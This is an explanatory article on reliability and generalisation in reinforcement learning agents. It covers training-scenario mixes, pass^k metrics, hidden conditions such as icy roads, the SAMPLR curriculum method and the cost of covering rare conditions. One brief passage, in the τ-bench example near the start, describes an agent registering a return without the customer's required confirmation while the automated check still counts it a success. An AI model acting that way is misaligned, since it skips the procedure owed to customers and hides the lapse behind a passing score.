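# Reliability and generalisation in reinforcement learning agents, and the training data each requires

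## How reinforcement learning agents are trained, and what reliability and generalisation mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, which may be a video game, a physics simulator, an office database or a real road. It receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. What an agent learns therefore depends on the situations people choose for it to practise in.

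Two aims affect that choice. The owner of an agent usually wants it to work nearly every time in one known place, which is reliability. The owner may also want it to handle situations it did not encounter in training, which is generalisation. Both words have several meanings in the research literature, and it matters a good deal which one is meant.

### One episode, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language models as customer-service agents in a simulated online shop. A second language model plays the customer, who writes, for example, that she wants to return a water bottle. The agent can reply or call one of the shop's software tools, for instance to look up the order or register the return. Each reply or tool call is an action. The agent chooses its actions based on what it has observed so far: the shop's written rules, the customer's messages and the results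 of earlier tool calls. The rule it uses to choose is its policy. Here the policy is a language model, which assigns probabilities to possible next actions rather than giving one fixed answer, so the agent can handle the same request well on one attempt and badly on another.

An episode is the whole conversation, from the first message to the last. When it ends, a program checks that the shop's database is in the correct state and that the agent gave the customer the facts she needed. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise, so a refund to the wrong credit card earns 0 even if the agent was polite. "Success" always means passing some check of this kind. Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 doesn't fully prove good service, because an agent may register the right return without asking the customer to confirm it. This breaks the shop's rules, but the check would miss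 it.

Training repeats the episode many times with different requests. Each time, the training program draws a situation, lets the policy act until the episode ends, computes the reward, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions from well-rewarded episodes more probable. Some environments give a reward at every step, for example for each metre a simulated robot walks. The goal is then to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, which *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) writes as E[Σ γ^t r_t]. Here r_t is the reward at step t, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

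### Scenarios, and how often each occurs

A scenario is one specific configuration of the environment, defined by settings written as θ (theta). For an agent handling a shop's customer requests, θ includes what the customer wants, what she bought, which rules apply and whether a tool is out of order. For a simulated robot, θ might hold the friction of its joints and the density of its torso. For a video game, it might be the number that generates the level. *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls θ the "context" and says that it stays fixed during an episode and changes only between episodes. The agent often sees only part of θ. A hidden condition is a part that affects the outcome but that the agent cannot find out before it has to act, such as a parcel missing in the warehouse when the tracking page does not show this yet.

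The training distribution, P_train(θ), gives how often each scenario occurs in training. The deployment distribution, P_use(θ), gives how often each occurs where the agent works. Training data are representative when the two distributions roughly agree. Coverage is the range of different scenarios that training includes, whatever their frequency in use. If five kinds of request make up nearly all of a shop's traffic, a data set with only those five, in similar proportions, is close to representative but has poor coverage.

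Write ρ(θ) for the probability that a given policy succeeds in one attempt at scenario θ. Its reliability is then

reliability = Σ P_use(θ) · ρ(θ), summed over all scenarios θ,

which is the probability of success on a scenario that turns up as it would in actual use. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a small example. An agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. Swap the shares and the same agent, with not one parameter changed, reaches 65%. So there is no such thing as the reliability of an agent apart from a stated mix of work. Nor does it help to run a badly mixed test more often: as Milletarì and Kundu note, extra attempts make the answer more precise without correcting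 the mix.

The agent with the highest overall success rate may not be the best one for a particular kind of work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on 507 simulated business tasks from five lines of work. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall success rate, 66.50%. Its rate was 80.71% in retail but 49.95% in travel and hotel bookings, where GPT-5.4 reached 68.12%.

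Training maximises a sum of the same form, with P_train in place of P_use and reward in place of success. If P_train gives no weight to a scenario that occurs in use, training does not reward success in it, and the agent depends on whatever carries over from the scenarios it practised.

### What one average hides

Even with the right mix of tasks, average reliability doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds on each task, which customers would notice. Two agents can both have a reliability of 90% if agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while agent B always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the other. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure that distinguishes them, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds.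 For a single task with success probability ρ, pass^k is ρ^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − ρ)^k.

| | One run | All 8 runs succeed (pass^8) | At least one of 8 succeeds (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: 90% on every task | 90% | 43% | over 99.9% |
| Agent B: always solves 90% of tasks, never the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Agent A scores 0.9^8, or 43%. Agent B scores 90% at any k, because nine tenths of the tasks contribute 1 and the rest contribute 0. Averaging over tasks before taking the eighth power would give 43% for both agents, and Milletarì and Kundu warn against this shortcut.

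Which agent is better depends on the shop. When A fails, a customer can try again, provided she notices the failure and it did no damage. Trying again won't help when B fails, but its failures are predictable, so the shop can pass those requests to its staff. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast between predictable and random failure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and observe that accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. The remedies probably differ as well, since B's record suggests that training left out a kind of task or failed to teach it, while A can do every task but none of them consistently.

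Real agents fall somewhere between agents A and B. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 fell from 66.50% on a single run to 47.53% at pass^20, while Kimi-K3, a model with published parameters, fell from 57.37% to 17.60%. The gap between the two models is about 9 points for average success and 30 points for success in all 20 runs. If Opus 5 had the same chance of success on every task, as agent A does, its pass^20 would be about 0.03%. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, as agent B does, its pass^20 would be 66.50%. So Opus 5 has a large group of tasks that it solves nearly every time, and Kimi-K3 has a much smaller one. The 20 runs were not exact repeats, since the simulated customer worded things differently each time. The customer was also designed to be cooperative and did not misremember facts or change her mind, so success rates might well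 be lower with real customers.

An average can also hide declines on individual tasks after training. Milletarì and Kundu compared the success rates of a model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 104 banking-support tasks before and after fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained policy. The average rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the observed rate rose on only 69 tasks, stayed level on 7 and fell on 28. Some of these changes are noise, since only 46 of them, counting both rises and falls, were large enough to clear a 95% confidence interval. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers often report only the average success rate, pass@1, and too often take it from a single run.

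Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" in a wider sense, borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering. It covers consistency across runs, robustness to small changes, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm a failure does. Their score for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of (2ρ − 1)², which gives agent A 0.64 and agent B the maximum of 1. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, which fits their aim of measuring reliability independently of capability. For choosing training data, the narrower sense, the probability of success in use, is more useful because it counts success.

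### Two kinds of generalisation

Kirk and colleagues argue that "generalisation" refers to a class of problems, and that a method which improves it in one setting may harm it in another. They classify research by how the test scenarios relate to the training scenarios. For years the standard practice was to test an agent on the same game it had trained on, which does not measure generalisation. In other research, the test scenarios may be new draws from the training distribution, or they may come from a different distribution.

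Procgen, a set of 16 arcade games from OpenAI, is the usual example of testing agents on new draws from the same distribution. A generator builds each level from a random number. Under the standard protocol, researchers train an agent on 200 levels and then test it on levels from the generator's full range. The generalisation gap is the agent's average result on the training levels minus its average result on the test levels. A small gap does not show that an agent performs well, because an agent that fails everywhere has a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at test performance in the specific setting of interest.

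Generalisation of this sort is part of reliability. The same conversation will rarely occur twice at the shop, so even an agent trained on perfectly representative data will almost always be handling new conversations from the same distribution as its training data.

Generalising outside the training distribution is harder. Xu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should cope with cities, weather and seasons it didn't train in. Some cases are harder than others, which Kirk and colleagues illustrate with a simulator that has two settings, friction and gravity. During training, either setting can vary between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.8 is a new combination of values the agent has already seen. A test with friction at 0.2 is harder because the agent has never seen that value. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard training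 methods to handle this last case, unless the designer builds in further knowledge or the agent can adapt as it goes.

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference on six small control tasks. In one, the agent has to keep a pendulum upright. The researchers either fixed the pendulum's length and mass at 1, drew each from the range 0.75 to 1.25, or drew each from just outside that range (0.5 to 0.75 and 1.25 to 1.5). Averaged over the six tasks, agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, reached their goal in 78% of episodes when training and test used the same fixed settings. They succeeded in 71% when both used the middle range, and in 48% when the test settings differed from those in training (a geometric mean of three such pairings). The drop varied a great deal between tasks. On a simulated one-legged hopping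 robot, the three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%. The networks were small by today's standards, so the order of the figures is more informative than their size.

### A thousand episodes for a hundred conditions

When training data are limited, using more of them to improve reliability leaves less for generalisation. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the shop can run only 1,000 training episodes and that its requests fall into 100 conditions. One condition, "where is my parcel?", accounts for 60% of requests. Another, a gift returned by someone other than the buyer, accounts for 0.1%.

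| | Share of requests | Episodes if sampled as in use | Episodes if sampled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?" | 60% | about 600 | 10 |
| Gift return by a non-buyer | 0.1% | about 1 | 10 |

A random sample of 1,000 requests contains one gift return on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.999^1000, or 37%.

For reliability in this shop, it looks sensible to train on each type of request as often as it occurs in use. One extra percentage point of success on parcel questions adds 0.6 points to the overall success rate, while going from never solving gift returns to always solving them adds 0.1. This reasoning assumes that the agent still has something to learn about parcels after its tenth episode. But the overall success rate counts every failure equally. If the shop handles 100,000 requests a year, about 100 of them are gift returns, and an agent that never learned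 the procedure fails all 100. If each failure sends money to the wrong person, the 0.1-point difference is a poor measure of the harm.

If the same agent is moved to a second shop that sells mostly presents, where gift returns make up 20% of requests, P_use changes but the policy does not. An agent that practised gift returns for ten episodes has some preparation for the new mix, while one with a single episode or none has almost no preparation. Varied practice also helps with requests that neither shop has received before. Kirk and colleagues observe that more episodes on the same scenarios help generalisation only up to a point, while even a little additional variety can improve it.

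The table shows episode counts, though, not success rates, and what an agent learns from one condition may carry over to others. If ten episodes are enough to master parcel questions, the other 590 add nothing and equal sampling does no harm. A larger budget also eases the conflict, since with 100,000 episodes equal sampling gives every condition 1,000. Real budgets vary widely. Packer and colleagues used 15,000 episodes for tasks as simple as balancing a pole, while Li and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model on a pool of just 187 tasks. To choose those tasks, Li and colleagues estimated how often the model already solved each candidate and dropped the ones it nearly always failed or nearly always solved, rather than selecting by frequency in use or aiming for equal shares. Their training algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task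 when every attempt ends the same way.

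## Matching the training mix to the conditions of use

To build a reliable agent, a developer must first work out the deployment distribution. *Sufficiency of training data*, guidance from safety engineers at the University of York for robots and other autonomous systems, sets the objective that training data should be "sufficiently representative" of the place of use and its scenarios. It also requires "sufficient coverage of all operating scenarios". A random sample can be representative but still fail to cover rare scenarios, such as the shop's gift returns.

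### Writing down the conditions of use

In the practical guidance to *Sufficiency of training data*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson name four properties that developers should check. Data are relevant if they fit the intended place of use, so German road signs are not relevant to a car that will drive in Britain. Data are complete if they contain suitable distributions and combinations of features across the whole range of use. Accuracy concerns errors in measurement and labelling. Balance concerns the proportions within the data set, such as the number of examples of each class.

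Balanced training data may not represent the conditions in which an agent is used. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) gives the example of a weather predictor that should learn from roughly equal numbers of samples from each month. That works because months occur about equally often. If a developer applied the same rule to dry and icy roads, half of the training would take place on ice, even if the agent would rarely encounter it in use.

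Imrie and colleagues adapt the four properties to reinforcement learning, where there is usually no fixed data set because the agent produces its own data by acting. The developer controls the simulator and the training plan, which sets where each episode starts, what it contains and when it ends. The simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics, cover the place of use and give the agent the kind of input it will receive there. The training plan has to make the agent explore and, where it helps, return to earlier states. Developers first describe the place of use, then set safety requirements, derive data requirements from them, and only then train the agent. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see.

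Imrie and colleagues try this on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal in an area with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. The vehicle must arrive with energy left on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle on at most 10% of missions. The training plan places every object uniformly at random. In 500 random test missions, the vehicle met all three requirements, with a 60.8% arrival rate, an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones and a 5.4% collision rate. The verification team then ran 250 missions that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Arrivals fell to 57.6% and time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle missed two of its requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the training and test plans.

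The fall in arrivals is within the noise of 250 trials, but time in unsafe zones rose by about half. How much this matters depends on how often real missions start beside an obstacle. If the measured rates are accurate, overall arrivals drop below 60% once more than a quarter of missions start there, since 0.75 × 60.8 + 0.25 × 57.6 = 60.0. In a warehouse with a pillar next to its loading bay, the share could easily exceed a quarter, and testing with uniform random placement would not reveal it. The requirement on unsafe zones limits each mission to 20 steps, but the test compares the average with that limit, and an average of 15.5 may include many missions above 20.

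### Four sources of conflict

Training on scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in use can conflict with training on a wide range of them, for four reasons. First, if a hidden condition is all that distinguishes two scenarios, the agent has to act the same way in both, so the best action depends on how common each one is. Second, if the number of training episodes is limited, each episode on a rare scenario leaves one fewer for common scenarios. Third, the policy network may have too few parameters to represent the best behaviour for every scenario. Fourth, training on new scenarios can make the agent forget some of what it learned on old ones.

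More training data helps when data is limited, a larger network helps when capacity is limited, and continued practice on old scenarios reduces forgetting. None of these helps when the agent cannot observe a relevant condition, because even a perfectly trained agent cannot act on information it does not have.

### The icy road

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates hidden conditions with the example of a self-driving car. Ice is rare on the car's roads and hard to spot in advance. Extra practice on ice could help because driving on it is difficult, but a car that meets much more ice in training than in use may learn to expect it and drive slowly even in fair weather.

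Some invented payoffs make the risk concrete. The car chooses between fast and slow driving before it knows whether the road is icy.

| | Dry road | Icy road | Average if 1% of trips are icy | Average if 50% of trips are icy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −100 | 8.90 | −45.00 |
| Slow | 6 | 4 | 5.98 | 5.00 |

If p is the share of icy trips, fast driving earns 10 − 110p on average and slow driving earns 6 − 2p. Fast driving is therefore better until p reaches 4/108, or 3.7%, and slow driving is better above that. A car that trains on roads with 50% ice learns to drive slowly, which is correct on those roads. On real roads with 1% ice, it earns 5.98 a trip when it could earn 8.90 by driving fast, a loss of about 2.9.

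Raising the share of icy trips from 1% to 50% changes the odds of ice from 1:99 to 1:1. For the choice between fast and slow, this is the same as counting each icy trip 99 times. A developer who knows this factor can cancel it by giving icy trips less weight in training.

The penalty for a crash matters as much as the frequency of ice. If the penalty is 1,000 instead of 100, fast driving averages −0.10 a trip at 1% ice, and slow driving becomes the better choice. The break-even share of ice falls to 0.4%. The car that trained on 50% ice would then behave correctly, but only by luck. Developers who add extra ice because they think the penalty is too small would do better to correct the reward. Colleagues could then check the penalty directly, and developers could correct it without changing the frequency of ice.

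The break-even share also shows how precisely the developer needs to know the frequencies. When the penalty for a crash is 100, any estimate between zero and 3.7% leads to the same choice. When the penalty is 1,000, the developer has to know whether ice occurs on more than 4 trips in 1,000.

Now suppose the car can see the ice. The best policy is then to drive fast on dry road and slowly on ice, however often trips are icy, and it earns 9.94 a trip when 1% of them are. The training mix therefore no longer changes what the car should learn, whether 1% or 50% of training trips are icy.

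When the agent has partial information about its conditions, a distorted training mix does harm when it moves the odds across the point where the best action changes. Suppose the car has a thermometer, all ice occurs in freezing weather, and 10% of trips take place in such weather. A freezing trip then has a 10% chance of ice. The best policy is to drive slowly when it is freezing and fast otherwise, which earns 9.58. Training with 50% ice teaches the same policy, as long as the dry trips keep their usual weather. It raises the apparent chance of ice on a freezing trip from 10% to 92%, but both figures are above 3.7%, the point at which driving slowly becomes the better choice. In a colder country, where half of all trips take place in freezing weather, the true chance is 2% and the car should drive fast. Training with 50% ice raises the apparent chance to 67%, so the car slows down and loses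 0.92 a trip.

### When a changed mix leaves the best policy the same

A curriculum selects training scenarios as learning proceeds, often those the agent can learn most from. This can make the distribution of inputs in training differ from the distribution in use, which statisticians call covariate shift. Jiang and colleagues call this curriculum-induced covariate shift, and they count it as a problem only if the best policy under the training mix differs from the best policy in use.

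Let h be the history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. The expected future reward from following a policy π is then

V(π | h) ∝ Σ P_use(θ) · P(h | θ) · V(π | h, θ), summed over all scenarios θ.

P(h | θ) is the probability that scenario θ produces history h, and V(π | h, θ) is the expected future reward if the scenario is θ. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Training on a different mix replaces P_use(θ) with P_train(θ).

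The replacement does not change which policy is best if two conditions hold. First, the agent must be able to work out the scenario from the history. Only one term of the sum then remains, and changing its weight multiplies every policy's value by the same number. Second, every scenario that occurs in use must have some probability in training, however small, because a scenario with zero probability has no term in the sum.

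The 2022 paper states the first condition slightly too strictly, as if the one remaining scenario had to produce the observed history with probability 1. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), corrects this to any probability above zero, which matters because chance events can give the same scenario many different histories. The thermometer example also shows that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the car could not tell whether there was ice, yet the changed mix sometimes did no harm.

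Both conditions concern the optimal policy, which takes the best action after every possible history. Real training stops well short of that. If ice is visible but appears on only one training trip in a hundred, the car may learn to slow down and still handle the ice badly, because it has had so little practice. The training mix can therefore have a large effect on the policy the agent learns, even when it has no effect on the optimal policy.

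For someone choosing data, it helps to sort the conditions of use by whether the agent can detect them before it acts. An online shop might have these three:

| Condition | Can the agent find out before it acts? | Effect on the best policy if training shows it too often |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the buyer returns a gift | Yes, if the customer mentions it | None |
| A software tool is out of order | Only by calling it once | The agent may avoid the first call |
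| A late parcel is lost, but the tracking page shows only a delay | No | The agent may send replacements too readily |

The developer can change the frequency of gift returns freely but needs to take more care with late parcels. Since the agent can see that a parcel is late, training may contain ten times as many late parcels as the shop really has, but the share of them that are lost should match the share the agent will meet in use. The shop has to take that share from records made after it knows which parcels turned up.

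Jiang and colleagues call the simplest way to match a training curriculum to the conditions of use "naive grounding". The curriculum proposes a scenario, and the training program then redraws the hidden settings at their real frequencies. But the agent gets little practice with rare hidden conditions. A car that meets ice on 1% of its training trips may choose the right speed on average and still be unable to recover from a skid.

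### SAMPLR: extra practice without false expectations

Jiang and colleagues designed a method, Sample-Matched Prioritized Level Replay (SAMPLR), that gives the agent more practice on rare hidden conditions without teaching it that they are common. It works as follows on a road with hidden ice:

1. The training program selects a track on which the agent has a high regret, meaning a large estimated shortfall from the best achievable score. The track may have a lot of ice.
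2. The agent drives on this track and arrives at some position, with a history behind it.
3. From the real frequency of ice and the history so far, the program computes how likely ice is on the road ahead.
4. The program copies the exact physical state of the car into a second simulator and redraws the ice ahead according to that probability.
5. The agent chooses an action. The second simulator computes the reward and the next state, and the learning algorithm uses these "fictitious" results.
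6. The first simulator carries out the same action on the selected track, and the process continues from the new position.

The agent practises the situations that the selected tracks produce, such as sliding sideways after a patch of ice, and learns what to expect next from the real frequencies.

In the racing experiment described below, the calculation at step 3 is simple. The share of icy sections varies from track to track, following a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of 1/16, or about 6%. The updated distribution is Beta(1 + icy, 15 + dry), where "icy" and "dry" are the numbers of each type of section the car has passed. If 4 of the first 20 sections were icy, the expected share of ice ahead rises to 5/36, or about 14%.

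SAMPLR needs a simulator that the program can reset to any state, and the real frequencies of the hidden conditions. Most simulated robots and games meet the first requirement. Where no resettable simulator exists, the program might learn a model of the environment, which Jiang and colleagues leave to future work. The frequencies are harder to obtain. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating them from samples when they are not known in advance, but an error in them would enter training at step 3.

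Jiang and colleagues also prove that SAMPLR limits the loss separately for every scenario that can occur, judged by what the agent could reasonably expect from its history. By contrast, if training at the real frequencies brings a car within 1 point per trip of the best possible average, and 1% of trips are icy, the car could still lose 100 points on every icy trip. The proof assumes that the program that selects tracks and the agent that learns them have reached a near-equilibrium in their contest. In his thesis, Jiang points out that such results for the underlying method do not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

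### What the experiments found

The first experiment by Jiang and colleagues used a game in which the agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open any locked doors, and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one of the two earns a reward, and the agent cannot determine which. The apple earns a reward of 3 in 70% of games, and the banana earns a reward of 10 in the other 30%. Always choosing the apple therefore earns 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 3.0. The apple becomes the better choice only if it is the rewarded fruit more than 10/13 (about 77%) of the time.

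Agents that trained with everything at its real frequency levelled off at a score of about 1.0 after 200 million steps. Their training mix was right, but they struggled to learn their way through the rooms. Agents with an uncorrected curriculum did worst, because the curriculum kept moving how often the apple was right back and forth across 77%, which changed the best choice. Agents did best with a curriculum that selected the rooms but left the fruit at its real frequency. They solved longer sequences of rooms and learned to choose the banana. SAMPLR is equivalent to this curriculum in this game, because the fruit affects nothing until the final reward. The correction helped less when the apple was right 50% or 30% of the time, because a curriculum would then have to distort the mix further to change the best choice.

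The second experiment used a car-racing game with black ice that the agent could not see. Acceleration and braking do not work on ice, which follows a Beta(1, 15) distribution in the intended use. Jiang and colleagues trained agents for 5 million steps, then tested them on models of Formula 1 circuits that were longer and more complex than the training tracks. Scores rise with the distance driven and the speed. The table gives the mean and standard error over 10 training runs.

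| Ice in the test | Everything at real frequency | Uncorrected curriculum | Curriculum with ice at real frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in intended use (about 6%) | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of sections | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

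Under the intended conditions, SAMPLR scored the same as the simpler correction, within the margin of error. With 40% ice, it scored 195 against 75. Its lead over all the other methods was statistically significant at 40%, 60% and 80% ice. In this game, SAMPLR therefore handled rare ice better with no measurable loss in ordinary use. However, no agent averaged a positive score at 60% ice or above.

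The uncorrected curriculum failed in the opposite way from the cautious car in the original example, because it showed agents ice less often than they would really meet it. Jiang and colleagues think the program kept selecting ice-free tracks because they allow higher scores, and therefore larger shortfalls. A developer who uses such a program should measure which conditions it selects, since a plausible guess about the direction of the bias can be wrong.

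These results probably show SAMPLR at its best. Jiang and colleagues gave it the exact distribution of ice and a perfect copy of the simulator, to separate the effect of the correction from the effect of errors in a learned model. With estimated frequencies and an imperfect simulator, the advantage might well be smaller.

### When training without noise works better

All of this supports the common rule of training an agent under the conditions in which it will work. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found cases where breaking the rule gave better results. They compare this approach to learning tennis indoors, without wind, before playing outdoors.

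The researchers built simplified versions of three Atari games, PacMan, Pong and Breakout, that were small enough to list every state and compute the probability of moving between any two states. To make a noisy version of a game, they added normally distributed random numbers to these probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. The game could then occasionally jump to a state that the normal rules make impossible. They also varied the layouts and the behaviour of the ghosts and the opponent's paddle, which gave 60 variants in total: 33 of PacMan, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout.

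Each comparison tested two groups of agents in the same noisy game, after one group had trained in that game and the other in the ordinary game. Most of the agents used Q-learning or SARSA, two older algorithms that here stored a value for each combination of state and action in a table, without a neural network. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and Bono and colleagues averaged the results over 500 agents.

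In several cases, agents trained on the ordinary game scored higher in the noisy tests than agents trained with noise. On one PacMan layout, this held for both algorithms, both noise levels and two ways of exploring, and the gap remained after 1,000 episodes. The effect also appeared without artificial noise. PacMan agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. The margin was smaller in Pong, where the change was in how the opponent's paddle moved.

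This is consistent with the theory. No policy can do better in the noisy game than the best policy for that game, so the agents trained with noise had failed to find it. Noise makes the result of each action vary more, so an agent needs more attempts to estimate how good the action is. The fixed learning rate of 0.05 may have contributed, because it lets every unusual outcome keep shifting the estimates. Similarly, agents in the apple-and-banana game reached a third of the possible score even with exactly the right frequencies. A representative mix sets the right goal for training, but other mixes may be easier to learn from.

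Bono and colleagues also looked at when the effect fails. They recorded which combinations of state and action each group had tried. The agents trained in the ordinary game did as well as those trained with noise, or better, when both groups had tried nearly the same combinations, but they tended to do worse when the groups had explored different parts of the game. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the correlations have an unexpected sign. Bono and colleagues report positive rank correlations, 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong, between the difference in exploration and the advantage of the agents from the ordinary game. If exploring different states hurts those agents, the correlations should be negative, so the paper may have made a mistake in defining one of the two quantities.

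The evidence is also limited to small games in which the agent sees the whole state, and Bono and colleagues have not tested the result in the real world. They repeated part of the PacMan work with DQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network, using 10,000 episodes and 50 agents, and report consistent results. They still list the extension to deep reinforcement learning as an open question.

A developer can check the effect of simplifying the training environment with fairly little effort by training one agent in a simplified environment and another in a realistic one, then testing both under the conditions of use. The simplified environment has a reasonable chance of working if the agent encounters much the same states there as in real use. It is a poor choice if it leaves out important situations that occur in real use, as when a tennis player has never faced a smash in training.

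## How much representative data high reliability needs

An agent trained on a representative sample learns to handle common conditions first, because it encounters them most often. After that, most of its failures occur in rare conditions, which seldom appear in additional data of the same kind. Each further cut in the failure rate therefore tends to need more episodes than the last.

### Counting the episodes

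Suppose a condition occurs in a share q of episodes and the agent needs m examples to learn it. A representative sample of N episodes contains Nq examples on average, so the developer needs

N = m/q episodes.

If a condition occurs once in 10,000 episodes and the agent needs 100 examples of it, a million episodes will provide that many on average. The actual number typically varies by about 10 in either direction, so nearly half of all samples of this size contain fewer than 100 examples. About 1.17 million episodes give a 95% chance of at least 100.

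The total also depends on how many rare conditions there are. The table describes an invented customer-service agent that needs 100 examples to learn each condition. It always succeeds in conditions it has learned and always fails in the others.

| Group | Number of conditions | Share of requests, each | Share of requests, together | Episodes for 100 examples of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9 | 9.9% | 88.9% | about 1,000 |
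| Uncommon | 10 | 1% | 10% | 10,000 |
| Rare | 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 1 million |
| Very rare | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 100 million |

After 1,000 episodes the agent fails on 11.1% of requests, and 9,000 more episodes bring that down to 1.1%. Getting to 0.1% takes another 990,000 episodes. If the rare group had the same total share of requests but held only ten conditions, each making up 0.1% of requests, 100,000 episodes would have covered it.

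In practice m is also uncertain. A gift return shares most of its steps with an ordinary return, so a few examples may be enough. But an agent that fails every attempt at a rare task may learn nothing from it, as with the algorithm Li and colleagues used.

### Oversampling and importance weights

A developer with a simulator can make rare conditions occur more often. If a condition normally occurs in one in 10,000 episodes and the developer raises its frequency to 10%, collecting 100 examples takes about 1,000 episodes instead of about a million.

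The training mix is then wrong, which matters when the agent can't observe the condition, as with hidden ice. Importance weights can correct the mix. The training program multiplies each episode's effect on the policy by

w(θ) = P_use(θ) / P_train(θ).

The rare episodes get a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, and the others get 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. Since P_train × w = P_use, the weighted average equals the average under the true mix.

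Oversampling with weights makes the rare condition's contribution to this average less noisy. A representative sample of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no example of the condition, and if it contains one, that example gets ten times its proper weight. In the oversampled set, 100 examples together get the correct weight, a tenth of an episode. If each failure in the rare condition carries a fixed penalty, the variance of the estimated contribution from these failures falls about a thousandfold.

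Training more on rare conditions leaves fewer ordinary episodes. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of unweighted episodes that would give the same precision for an outcome that varies equally in all conditions. Here the effective sample size is about 900 out of 1,000, a small loss. The loss grows with the number of rare conditions. If the developer gives half of training to the 100 rare conditions in the table, each gets 0.5% and needs 20,000 episodes for its 100 examples. The effective sample size is then about 10,200 out of 20,000.

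Weighting in the other direction, to make up for a condition that is too rare in the data, reduces the effective sample size much more. Suppose a condition makes up 10% of use but only 1 in 10,000 recorded episodes. Each example of it needs a weight of 1,000, and a million episodes have an effective sample size of about 9,900. Only 100 of those episodes determine what the agent learns about a tenth of its work.

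Recorded data can also require a second weight, because another policy, such as a human driver, chose the actions. This weight is the agent's probability of each action divided by the other policy's, multiplied over all the steps. If the squared ratio averages 1.1 per step and the steps are independent, the squared weight averages about 13,800 after 100 steps. A million recorded episodes then have an effective sample size of about 73.

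A weight of 0.001 also cuts each rare episode's effect on the policy to a thousandth, which cancels much of the benefit of practice. The developer can usually leave the weights out unless the condition is hidden.

### Conditions missing from the list

Oversampling requires a list of conditions, and weighting also requires their frequencies in use. If a condition is ten times as common as the developer thinks, its weight is ten times too small. The relative error of a frequency estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of occurrences, so 100 occurrences give an error of about 10%. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 records, collecting 100 occurrences again takes about a million records. Records of ordinary business are often cheaper than training episodes, but a shop with 100,000 requests a year would need ten years to collect a million.

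Weighting the records cannot account for a condition that nobody has listed and no record contains. The Good–Turing estimate from statistics approximates the chance that the next request will be of a type not seen before. It equals the share of recorded requests whose type appears exactly once. If 50 of 10,000 requests were the only ones of their type, the next request has about a 0.5% chance of being a new type. Someone must first sort the requests into types, and the estimate does not identify the missing ones.

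### The curse of rarity in driving

Driving researchers have long faced this problem because serious danger is rare in ordinary traffic. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, observed that available driving data often contain only typical behaviour. They built a model of road users' behaviour and used it to estimate the probability of rare events and generate new traffic situations. This fills gaps in the data, but any mistake in the behaviour model carries over into the generated traffic.

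Liu and Feng (2022; published in *Nature Communications* in 2024) argued in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that rarity is the underlying cause of many difficulties with self-driving cars, from perception to decision-making and safety testing. They also found that it hinders the use of deep learning.

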